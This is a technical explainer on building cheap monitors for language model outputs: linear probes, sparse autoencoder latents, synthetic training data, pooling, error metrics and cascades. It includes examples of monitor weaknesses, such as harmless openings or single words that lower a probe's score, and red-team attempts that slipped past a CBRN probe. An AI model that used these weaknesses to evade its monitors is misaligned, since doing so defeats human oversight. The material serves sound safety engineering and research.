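# Cheap classifiers for monitoring language model outputs without labelled data for each concept

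## Monitors, probes and sparse autoencoders: the basics

A monitor is a classifier that reads a language model's inputs or outputs and raises an alarm on unwanted content. Companies run monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough by itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for the monitors built at Google DeepMind. A concept is what a monitor looks for, as a person would name it, such as harassment or a leaked password. A second language model can act as the monitor, but if it is about as capable as the first, it may double the cost of the service. Small classifiers are far cheaper, but they usually need labelled examples, which somebody has marked as containing the concept or not.

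Researchers have tried several ways to avoid labelling data for each concept. A language model can write the training examples. A sparse autoencoder, which is a type of neural network, can supply thousands of candidate detectors without being trained for any particular concept, and a small text-only model can learn to imitate those detectors. Researchers can also describe the concept to a language model and ask it to judge whether an output matches the description.

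The operator of a customer-service chatbot might want to flag replies that leak personal data, then harassment a month later, and later still something nobody has thought of yet. In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire describes a filter it built for a similar purpose. The filter marks names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages sent to the Japanese firm Rakuten's AI agents, rather than in the agents' replies. It had to read every message, so it had to use little compute, and a miss was worse than a false alarm. The engineers could not train on real customers' data, so all their training examples were synthetic.

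### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes the vector at a given layer as a running sum of the token's input embedding and the output of every attention and feed-forward block so far. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model behind the Rakuten filter, each vector has 4,096 entries. A monitor that reads the activations of the model it monitors adds almost no computation, because the model has already produced them. Goodfire instead ran Llama as a "sidecar" next to the main model, which requires an extra pass through a small model.

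A probe is a small classifier on these activations. The linear kind computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation vector, w is a vector of the same length and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Building the probe therefore comes down to finding w and b, and there are two standard ways to find w.

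The difference in means is the simpler one. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract: w = μ₊ − μ₋. Marks and Tegmark introduced this as "mass-mean probing" in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Logistic regression takes more work. It turns the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) and adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

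where the label y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this loss with an added penalty on large weights, a common guard against fitting the accidents of a small training set.

Four invented texts with two-dimensional activations are enough to work both by hand.

| Text | h | Personal data | Mean-difference score | Logistic score | Harassment |
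| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soup recipe | (0, 1) | no | −6 | −1 | no |
| Polite reply giving a customer's address | (2, 1) | yes | −2 | 1 | no |
| Insult | (4, 5) | no | 2 | −1 | yes |
| Insult giving the victim's phone number | (6, 5) | yes | 6 | 1 | yes |

The two texts with personal data average (4, 3) and the other two average (2, 3), so the difference in means is w = (2, 0). Setting b = −6 gives the midpoint between the averages a score of zero. If any score above zero raises an alarm, this probe catches the insulting leak, misses the polite one and raises a false alarm on the plain insult. It makes these errors because both classes vary widely along a direction related to insults, and the difference in means ignores that spread. Logistic regression with a light penalty tends toward w = (1, −1) and b = 0, up to a scale factor, which classifies all four texts correctly.

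Sadeghi and Becker study directions intermediate between the difference in means and logistic regression, using a family proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Here I is the identity matrix and Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much examples of one class vary and in which directions. When λ is very large, the direction is that of the difference in means, μ₊ − μ₋, and lowering λ corrects more for the spread within the classes. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and data are plentiful, full correction (λ = 0) gives the same direction as logistic regression. On three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, detecting truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had λ at roughly one to ten times the average variance per dimension, so some correction helped. The choice need not matter much, however. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared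 the two methods on 500 concepts in Google's Gemma-2 models and found no statistically significant difference.

Now the operator wants to flag harassment. The logistic probe for personal data scores the two insults −1 and 1, and the two polite texts also −1 and 1, so it can't separate them. Relabelling the same four texts gives average activations of (5, 5) for the insults and (1, 1) for the polite texts, so w = (4, 4), and w·h is 36 and 44 for the insults and 4 and 12 for the polite texts. The activations are the same as before, but computing the new w required new labels. Wu and colleagues used 144 labelled examples per concept, half of them positive. The negatives could be shared across many concepts, but each new concept needed its own positives.

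### Sparse autoencoders and captions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that encodes an activation vector in many thousands of units, called latents, only a few of which are active, and then rebuilds the vector from them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) motivate SAEs with a hypothesis called superposition. It holds that a language model may represent more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, and that this works because few features are present at any one time. If this is right, we should be able to recover the directions by looking for a set that describes every activation vector with only a few of its members.

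In the notation of Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, lightly adapted, the network and its training loss are:

```
encoder:  z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
decoder:  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec
loss:     ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁
```

Each row of W_enc, with its entry of b_enc, scores h as a linear probe would. The function σ then sets most of these scores to zero. In the original design it replaces negative values with zero (ReLU); later designs zero everything below a learned cut-off (JumpReLU) or keep only the k largest values (TopK). The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. The set of these directions is called the dictionary. In the loss, the first term measures how far the reconstruction ĥ is from h, and the second adds up the latent values. Raising α leaves fewer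 latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

This loss has no label y, because the target is the activation vector itself. Any text can therefore be used for training, and Goodfire used general web text in English and Japanese.

A dictionary of two directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1), can rebuild the four toy texts exactly. Take the soup recipe's vector (0, 1) as b_dec. The polite leak is then that vector plus 2 × (1, 0), the plain insult is that vector plus 4 × (1, 1), and the insulting leak is that vector plus both. The two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), would also rebuild every text exactly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the first dictionary. With all directions scaled to length 1, so that training can't reduce the penalty by lengthening them, the latent values over the four texts sum to about 15.3 for the first dictionary and 20 for the axes. Before scaling, the first dictionary's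 encoder is z₁ = max(0, h₁ − h₂ + 1) and z₂ = max(0, h₂ − 1). The first latent fires on exactly the texts with personal data, along the same direction (1, −1) that logistic regression found using labels.

The example is contrived because its two latents match two concepts chosen in advance. Goodfire's SAE has 32,768 latents for 4,096 dimensions, and Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs with about a million latents in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The loss doesn't tie any latent to a concept an operator cares about, and training produces numbered latents without names.

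Captions, which are short descriptions of what a latent fires on, fill that gap. A language model usually writes them. Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 text samples on which a latent was active and asked it for a description. A language model then used only that description to predict the latent's values on other text. The caption's score was the correlation between the predicted and true values. Two early captions were "parts of individual names, especially last names", which scored 0.33, and "legal terms and court case references", which scored 0.19. Dugan and colleagues do much the same with a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and keep only latents whose captions pass a minimum score, 0.7 in their strict setting. Someone who finds a well-captioned latent for personal data can turn it into a detector by setting a threshold on its value.

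A latent's caption is added after training and doesn't affect what the latent does, so it can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-9B that identified Italian subject matter almost perfectly, but its caption was about researchers and scientific authors.

An SAE probe is a classifier trained on SAE latents instead of raw activations. Like an ordinary probe, it needs labels for each concept. Kantamneni and colleagues ran labelled texts through an SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positives and negatives, and fitted a logistic regression to those. The Rakuten filter is also an SAE probe.

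### From token scores to one score per passage

A probe or a latent scores every token. Goodfire kept the token scores, because a filter that removes a phone number has to locate it. Most monitors need one score for the whole passage, which can be the last token's score, the mean or the maximum. Take a ten-token reply in which nine tokens score −1 and one token in the middle, the end of a phone number, scores 6. The last token's score is −1, the mean is −0.3 and the maximum is 6. If the reply has a hundred tokens and the other 99 score −1, the mean falls to −0.93. The maximum stays at 6, but a longer text is more likely to contain a stray token that scores high.

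Reading only the last token still captures some information from earlier tokens, because attention carries it forward. Kantamneni and colleagues use the last token in their main experiments for this reason. A fourth option is to learn the pooling. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attention probe, in which a trained query vector assigns each token a weight and a linear classifier takes the weighted average as input.

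Sadeghi and Becker compared the fixed rules on truthfulness and sentiment. The maximum scored between 0.04 and 0.10 AUROC (a measure of ranking accuracy explained below) lower than the last token in all six combinations of model and concept. However, they had fitted the direction on last tokens and then applied it to every token, which weakens this evidence against the maximum. The mean did slightly worse than the last token on truthfulness and about as well on sentiment, which is spread over a whole review. Pooling can thus shift a comparison between methods by several points. Unfortunately, Wu and colleagues specify the maximum when they define their detection task and the mean when they report its results.

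### Counting errors

Say the operator runs a monitor for personal data on 1,000 replies and checks every one by hand.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal data present | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 20 | 930 | 950 |

- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 40/60, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor catches: 40/50, or 80%. The false negative rate is the remaining 20%.
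- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that set off an alarm: 20/950, or 2.1%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 0.73. It is low if either of the two is low.

Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that actually contains the concept (5% here). As the concept gets rarer, precision falls even if the monitor stays the same.

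All four figures change when the operator moves the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the toy table, the mean-difference probe scored the two texts with personal data −2 and 6, and the two without it −6 and 2. The positive text scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

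AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use, so it can hide large differences between classifiers. On one test set for spotting AI-written text, Dugan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.925 for a fine-tuned model and 0.910 for an SAE-based version of it. At a 5% false positive rate, the fine-tuned model caught 78% of the AI-written texts and the SAE-based version caught 64%.

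### Distillation

Distillation means training a small student model to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton and colleagues, introduced the familiar version, in which the student matches the teacher's whole distribution over answers instead of just the top one. The teacher's raw scores are first divided by a "temperature" that flattens the distribution. With raw scores of 4 and 0 for two classes, the teacher's probabilities are 98% and 2% at temperature 1, and 73% and 27% at temperature 4, which gives the student a stronger signal about the runner-up. The training texts can be unlabelled, because the teacher's outputs serve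 as the targets. For monitoring, the teacher can be a dictionary of latents on a large model and the student a small model that sees only the text. Because its targets come from the teacher, the student is also trained to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

### Three uses of labels

"Without labels" is ambiguous because labels can be used to train a monitor's detector, choose its threshold and measure its errors.

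Training uses labels if they help determine which direction or latent the monitor reads. This includes fitting w, as well as testing latents on labelled examples and keeping the best one. Wu and colleagues include a variant of the second kind, SAE-A, which selects its latent using the same 144 examples that the probes train on. Choosing a latent by reading captions does not count as using labels.

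Setting a threshold often requires its own labelled data. Kramár and colleagues use a separate validation set to minimise a weighted sum of false positive and false negative rates, with the most weight on false positives for harmless requests. Wu and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises F1. An operator who has no positive examples can still run the monitor on traffic known to be harmless and choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false positive rate, but the recall will be unknown.

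Measuring a detector's errors requires labels, which should come from data not used in the other two steps. Kramár and colleagues share no prompts between training, validation and test sets, and they choose test sets that differ in kind from the training data. Goodfire trained on synthetic messages but tested on real ones from Rakuten, which varied more in format and length. Even a detector built without labels needs many positive examples to measure its recall well. With the 50 positives in the table above, a measured recall of 80% is compatible with a true recall of about 69% to 91%.

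## The case for training a separate probe for each concept

The case for training a separate probe for each concept is that labels are useful and language models have made them easy to produce. The toy example seemed to favour a monitor that does without labels, because each new concept needed new ones. But labels let an operator specify exactly which replies should raise an alarm. If a reply that gives out a customer's phone number should raise one and a reply that gives the company's own support line should not, the operator can put both in the training set with opposite labels. Operators also need labelled positives to measure recall, even if the monitor is trained without them. A language model can now write the examples, and an operator who asks for a reply that leaks a phone number already knows how to label it.

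### From a written definition to a tested probe

The recipe has six steps.

1. Write down the concept. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, gives the generating model a one-line task, a paragraph that defines the class and one hand-written contrastive example.
2. Generate positives. Wu and colleagues draw an instruction at random from a pool and ask GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for a response that incorporates the concept. They first have it sort the concept into text, code or maths, so that a concept about syntax errors produces code with errors in it and not essays about errors.
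3. Collect ordinary negatives. Wu and colleagues use the monitored model's normal responses to random instructions.
4. Collect hard negatives, which resemble positives but lack the concept. Wu and colleagues look for related words with a second meaning and generate texts that use that meaning. For a concept about river banks, this could be a text about a savings bank.
5. Run every text through the monitored model, store the activations at one or more layers, and fit the probe.
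6. Test the probe on examples that played no part in the earlier steps, ideally real ones.

In Wu and colleagues' version, GPT-4o mini writes the positives and Gemma-2 writes the ordinary negatives, so the two groups differ in style as well as in the concept, and a probe can use either difference to tell them apart. GPT-4o mini also writes the hard negatives, which would expose a probe that relied on style, but these appear only in the test set. Training on some of them would probably help.

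Wu and colleagues put the cost of generating an example at less than $0.00006 in early 2025. Their 144 examples per concept therefore cost less than $0.00864, and 500 concepts cost less than $4.32. The actual cost is lower because the concepts share negative examples.

That price covers only generating the text. Somebody has to check that the examples fit the definition, and at one minute each, reading 144 examples takes almost two and a half hours. Hard negatives need extra prompts and some thought about what a probe might confuse with the concept. Real test data probably takes the most work. For two of three concepts, Checkervarty used evaluation sets with 2,054 conversations in total and required two language-model judges to agree with every label. More than 600 of the conversations (30–40%) were also checked by hand.

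### How many examples, and of what kinds

Whether 144 examples are enough depends on the concept. Checkervarty trained probes on Google's 2025 model Gemma-3-27B to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The training sets had between 10 and 590 synthetic examples from each of four generating models. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.024 for the high-stakes probes and at most 0.055 for the harm probes. For the instruction probes, the drop was between 0.08 and 0.21, and two of the four were still improving at 590 examples.

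The instruction concept covered six kinds of failure in these tests, such as refusing a harmless request or contradicting a document that the user supplied. The probes learned any single kind about as fast as they learned the other concepts, reaching half of their eventual gain after about 11 examples, compared with 7 for high-stakes and harm. But examples of one kind of instruction failure did little to help the probes detect the others. When Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and scored them on the remaining kinds, the AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes, 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instructions.

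An operator can measure this transfer on generated text before seeing any real traffic. If K is the number of kinds and T is the transfer AUROC, Checkervarty estimates that a mixed training set has to be larger than a single-kind set by a factor of

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

R is 1 when T = 1, because each kind covers all the others, and rises to K when T = 0.5, because no kind covers any other. For the instruction concept, K = 6 and T = 0.80 give R = 3, but the measured factor was about 5, so the formula is a rough guide at best.

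At the price above, 590 examples cost less than four cents, so the harder part is knowing which kinds to ask for. When the prompt only defined the concept, the instruction probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 after 590 examples. Describing the kinds of conversation in the test sets raised the score by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generating models. Kramár and colleagues also found that their Gemini probes needed diverse training data to generalise broadly. Checkervarty's probes had some further help, because training used 290 to 1,908 labelled examples per concept, from the same sources as the test sets, to decide when to stop.

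An operator who has a few real positives can add synthetic ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) started with 1 to 10 real spam emails and had GPT-4o mini write more. For the five best probe designs, doubling the positives with synthetic emails raised recall by about 10 percentage points at a 1% false positive rate, roughly as much as doubling the real ones. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 gave worse results than doubling them. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to overfit to the generator's style, and they also found some nearly identical emails among the generated ones. Adding real negatives was safer. With so few positives, training on all 1,750 ordinary emails instead of only as many as there were positives raised AUROC by 0.045.

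### High-stakes interactions

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) applied the recipe to one broad concept, high-stakes interactions. These are interactions where a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as when it gives medical or investment advice.

When McKenzie and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for examples, it relied too much on particular words to signal high or low stakes. They instead had it first write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given topic, type of user and type of impact. In one pair, a teacher's class finds dead fish on a beach and traces them to illegal dumping by a chemical plant, while another teacher's pupils lose interest in a compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two messages as similar as it could, in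 one of four languages and in varying tones, lengths and styles. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped messages with middling scores or low confidence. They also trained a classifier on word counts alone and removed the messages containing the words that best predicted the stakes. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues say the final dataset has about 8,000 examples.

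The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of pooling the tokens, and the best three used the whole text: the mean, an attention probe, and a softmax probe, which gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. Reading only the last token worked poorly, unlike in Sadeghi and Becker's tests on truthfulness.

For testing, McKenzie and colleagues collected 6,461 examples from six existing datasets. These contain chatbot conversations, records of models calling software tools, medical notes, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and prompts in several languages that people wrote to elicit harmful output. GPT-4o labelled these too. People who checked a sample agreed with its labels 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time, so the labels are reasonable, but a probe may still be learning what GPT-4o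 labels as high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous cases and made half of each test set positive, whereas real traffic includes ambiguous cases and usually has far fewer positives.

| Monitor | Mean AUROC on the six test sets | Estimated operations per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 16,384 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 0.877 | 16 billion |
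| Prompted Llama-3.3-70B | 0.929 | 140 billion |

The probe also beat a prompted Gemma-3-12B. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned two mid-sized models on the same synthetic data. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did better than the probe, but the fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B did worse, perhaps because they had tuned its training settings less thoroughly. The gap between the probe and the best monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, is uncertain because the paper's appendix lists that monitor's score as 0.970 in one place and 0.929 in another.

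McKenzie and colleagues say that an 8-billion-parameter monitor uses about a million times as much compute as the probe, a ratio of 16 billion to 16,384. This assumes that the operator is already running Llama-3.3-70B to serve users. If the operator had to run that model just to obtain the activations, the probe would use more compute than the monitor.

AUROC somewhat overstates the probe's performance. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to use alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They propose a cascade in which the probe scores every item and a language model also scores those whose probe scores lie closest to the median. The final score for those items is the average of the two. A cascade that sent 40% of items to the fine-tuned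 Llama-3.1-8B performed as well as running that model on every item. No cascade beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, though some came close with much less computation.

The median is a sensible place to look for uncertain items when half of all items are positive. In ordinary traffic, positives are rare, so the median message would be plainly harmless. McKenzie and colleagues themselves say they would not recommend this routing rule for deployment.

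Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words, despite the filtering. It classified a message about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious message. Jokes and harmless openings could also lower the score, as in a request for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona followed by instructions for harassing people in the street. On the mental health posts, the probe falsely flagged short remarks like "What's the schedule?"

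McKenzie and colleagues report that, on the datasets for which they had set aside real examples, 32 labelled examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than every prompted model in the comparison. Even then, probes trained on both real and synthetic data did better than probes trained on the real examples alone. The best use of synthetic labels here was therefore to get a probe started. The one-cent figure compares with a computing cost of about $7,000 for the whole project, much of it for failed experiments and debugging.

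### One label per exchange, one score per token

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such a monitor should be able to stop a reply partway through, so it needs a score at every token. But the training labels only mark whole exchanges between user and model as harmful or harmless. Copying a harmful exchange's label to each of its tokens would train the monitor to give higher scores to any harmless opening as well.

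The probe joins the activations h_t from all of the model's layers into one long vector for each token and computes a score z_t = w·h_t + b. During training, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Averaging scores over a window of tokens prevents a single stray token from setting off an alarm. It would also hide a leaked phone number that shows up in only one token's score, so the method suits content that spans many tokens, such as instructions. In use, an exponential moving average replaces the window because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

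They also weight the loss. Let ℓ_t be the logistic loss at token t, computed from the smoothed score and the label of the whole exchange. The loss for the exchange is then

L = Σ a_t ℓ_t, with a_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

The weights a_t add up to 1, and tokens with high scores get most of the weight. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use τ = 1. Suppose an exchange has three positions, with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3. The loss depends on the label as follows.

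| Label of the exchange | Plain average of the losses | Weighted loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the plain average penalises the two low scores heavily, although the text may well have been harmless up to that point. The weighted loss barely penalises them. If the exchange is harmless, the score of 3 is a false alarm, and the weighted loss penalises it about three times as heavily as the plain average does. A monitor that cuts off replies needs this heavier penalty because one false alarm at any token blocks the rest of the answer.

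The synthetic training data followed a "constitution", a written set of rules for this subject. The probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on graded labels from a classifier fine-tuned from the same model, a form of distillation. The original yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Using more than a quarter of the dataset did not improve the probe.

To test the probe alone, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They ran it on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain harmful information. About 1.4% of these attempts produced a harmful answer that the probe didn't flag. At the same refusal rate, the probe did better than a classifier fine-tuned from a small internal model and almost as well as one three times that size, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe did worse without the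 smoothing, without the weighting, or with fewer layers.

The probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often, although the paper gives no figure. This is a drawback for operators with many scientists among their users, because a threshold that blocks 0.1% of general chat may block far more of the scientists' questions.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. McKenzie and colleagues list more layers and longer vectors for the same model. With their figures, the probe would need about 667,000 operations, still only about one 12,000th of what the classifier needs. Anthropic's later system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a probe as the first stage of a cascade. In a December 2025 trial on production traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of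 the traffic to a classifier that uses more compute.

These results show that a linear probe can compete with fine-tuned language models on a hard concept. They may not extend to a one-cent probe, because Anthropic put far more work into the data for this one subject than most operators could put into each concept on a long list.

### Probes trained on existing labelled datasets

In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (September 2026), Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi trained a classifier on public datasets that already had labels instead of generating examples for a concept. The classifier is a six-layer neural network that reads the last token's activations at the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Its layer sizes add up to about 13.9 million weights, although the paper states 12.6 million. A linear probe on the same activations would have 4,097.

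The classifier reached an F1 of 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, where WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model, scored 81.9%. On BeaverTails it reached 82.7%, below WildGuard's 84.4% and the best guard model's 89.9%. Khatri and colleagues took the guard models' scores from other papers and did not run the models under the same conditions. Their classifier also had the advantage of training on data from the same source as each test.

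Their highest figure, 99.1% on WildJailbreak, is for plain harmful and harmless requests, and leaves out the dataset's disguised harmful requests. They also conclude that safety information is "linearly separable" in the activations, but report no linear probe to support this. BeaverTails contains about 364,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs, so an F1 of 83% suggests that having many labels does not make a broad concept like harm easy to detect, at least from one layer of one 8-billion-parameter model.

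### Blind spots, synthetic text and upkeep

Someone has to think of a concept before anyone can train a probe for it. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that overlooked concepts become blind spots. Probes take so little compute that they imagine running more than 50 at once on every interaction. But an operator with probes for personal data and harassment can't count on either to flag a reply that gives dangerous advice about wiring. The same problem occurs within a concept. With Checkervarty's instruction probes, a kind of failure that nobody lists in the prompt may be missing from the training data.

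Synthetic examples may also differ from real traffic in ways that are hard to see. The high-stakes probes scored above 0.99 AUROC on held-out synthetic examples but 0.916 on the external test sets. Checkervarty found a similar gap within single kinds of conversation. Probes trained on real examples reached 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated examples of the same kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, and adding more did not close the gap. Goodfire's Rakuten filter also had to work on real traffic after training on synthetic examples.

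One likely reason is that the examples are written to fit a label chosen beforehand. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, argue that this leaves traces of the label in the vocabulary. They examined seven public benchmarks for detecting violations of written rules, and on four of them a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of about 0.90 or more without seeing the rules. They also built a difference-in-means probe on Llama-3.2-1B and tested it on each of 11 datasets, leaving that dataset out of training. The probe averaged 0.728, the same as a word-count classifier.

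Llama-3.2-1B is a very small model, and the high-stakes probe on Llama-3.3-70B did far better than word counts on its external test sets. Operators should still run the word-count classifier as a check. If that classifier does as well as the probe on the test data, the test can't show that the probe has learned anything beyond vocabulary.

Finally, each probe has to be maintained. If a company must delete personal data within 90 days, keeping it for 400 days is a violation. If the operator extends the limit to two years, the same case becomes acceptable, but a probe will not take account of the change until somebody writes new examples and retrains it. Sadhu and colleagues found that deleting the rule or replacing it with another barely changed the accuracy of their probe and the guard models they tested, so these detectors were responding to a general impression of wrongdoing. Thresholds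 also need adjusting. When Sadhu and colleagues applied a fixed threshold to new subject areas, the false positive rate rose as high as 77–94%.

The operator also has to refit every probe for each new version of the monitored model, because w and b were fitted to the old version's activations. This means running the existing labelled texts through the new model, fitting the probes again and choosing new thresholds. A script can do most of this, but someone still has to check the results for each concept.

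## The case for using sparse autoencoder latents as ready-made detectors

With probes, an operator has to check examples and refit a classifier for each concept. Training one SAE on unlabelled text yields thousands of candidate detectors at once, and somebody else may already have done the training. Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes dictionaries of about a million latents for a single layer. An operator who thinks of a new concept can search the latents' captions instead of writing examples, and may have a detector running within an hour. Latents are also learned from ordinary text, so they can't reflect the style of a model that wrote examples of the concept, as probes trained on synthetic data can.

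### From a caption to a working detector

Suppose a shop sells lamps through a chatbot and wants a person to review any reply that explains how to wire a lamp. The chatbot writes 40,000 replies a day and the staff can review 40, so the alarm budget is 0.1% of replies. All the numbers, captions and sentences in this example are invented.

1. Search the captions for words such as "wiring", "electrician" and "voltage". Three latents come up, with the captions "instructions for connecting electrical wires", "electronic circuit components" and "warnings about electric shock". The shop picks the first. In a large dictionary, captions about grammar or formatting can clutter the results, and *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a prompt with which a language model can filter them out.
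2. Read the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, which turn out to come from repair manuals. Then read some on which it fires weakly, which are about speaker cables and car batteries.
3. Write a few fresh sentences, including near misses, and run them through the model.
4. Pool the token values into one score per reply. The shop uses the maximum, because one sentence of wiring advice in a long reply is enough to matter.
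5. Score 50,000 past replies, which nobody has labelled, and set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile. The latent fires somewhere in 1,900 of these replies. The 50th highest score is 4.3 and the 51st is 4.1, so the shop sets the threshold at 4.2.

| Fresh sentence | Wiring advice | Highest value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Join the brown wire to the terminal marked L. | yes | 9.2 |
| Switch off the breaker, then swap the old dimmer for the new one. | yes | 5.1 |
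| Twist the bare copper ends together and tape them. | yes | 0 |
| The lamp comes with a two-metre black cable. | no | 1.6 |
| Plug the speaker cable into the green socket. | no | 3.8 |

The detector flags the first two sentences and neither of the near misses. It fails to flag the sentence about copper ends, and lowering the threshold would not help because the latent does not activate on that sentence.

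The percentile controls the number of alarms but not how many of them are right. If the shop reads the 50 flagged replies and finds wiring advice in 35, the precision is about 70%. The recall is unknown, and the budget may keep it low. If 0.5% of replies contain wiring advice, that is 200 a day. Forty alarms could catch at most 20% of them, and at 70% precision would catch 14%. The budget is also approximate because only 50 replies were above the threshold. The long-run average could be from about 30 to 53 alarms a day, even if customers keep asking about the same things.

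The shop was lucky that its concept is a topic. To flag only dangerous wiring advice, it would need a latent that separates it from safe advice, and the dictionary may not have one.

### A latent with a fixed threshold is a linear probe

Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU SAEs. In these, a latent has the value

z = w·h + b if w·h + b > θ, and z = 0 otherwise

where w is the latent's row of the encoder matrix, b is its bias and θ is a cut-off that the SAE learned in training. If the monitor raises an alarm when z > t, this is the same as raising one when

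w·h + b > max(t, θ)

That is a linear probe, with a dot product, a bias and a cut-off. The only difference is that w and b come from training the dictionary instead of from labels for the concept. For example, the first latent in the toy dictionary described earlier was z₁ = max(0, h₁ − h₂ + 1), which is the same design with θ = 0. With an alarm threshold of 1, it raises an alarm exactly when h₁ − h₂ > 0, which makes it the logistic probe for personal data, with w = (1, −1) and b = 0.

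The detector doesn't need the decoder, so the operator can keep only one encoder vector and its bias. Thresholding the latent is still equivalent to thresholding its linear score after taking the maximum over tokens, because the maximum exceeds the threshold t exactly when some token's score does, but not after taking the mean, because the latent sets low scores to zero before they are averaged.

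If a latent and a probe read the same layer and are pooled this way, any difference in their accuracy must therefore come from w and the threshold. Training fits a probe's w to the operator's concept, but a latent's w to reconstructing activations.

In a TopK SAE, only the k latents with the highest scores keep their values, so whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents' scores. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) uses an SAE with 82,944 latents, of which 64 can be active on any one token. Suppose k = 2 and the wiring latent's score, w·h + b, is 5 on each of two tokens. It fires on the first, where the next-highest scores are 3 and 2, but not on the second, where latents for insults and phone numbers score 8 and 7. A cut-off on w·h + b would give the same answer on both tokens, so this latent is not a linear probe.

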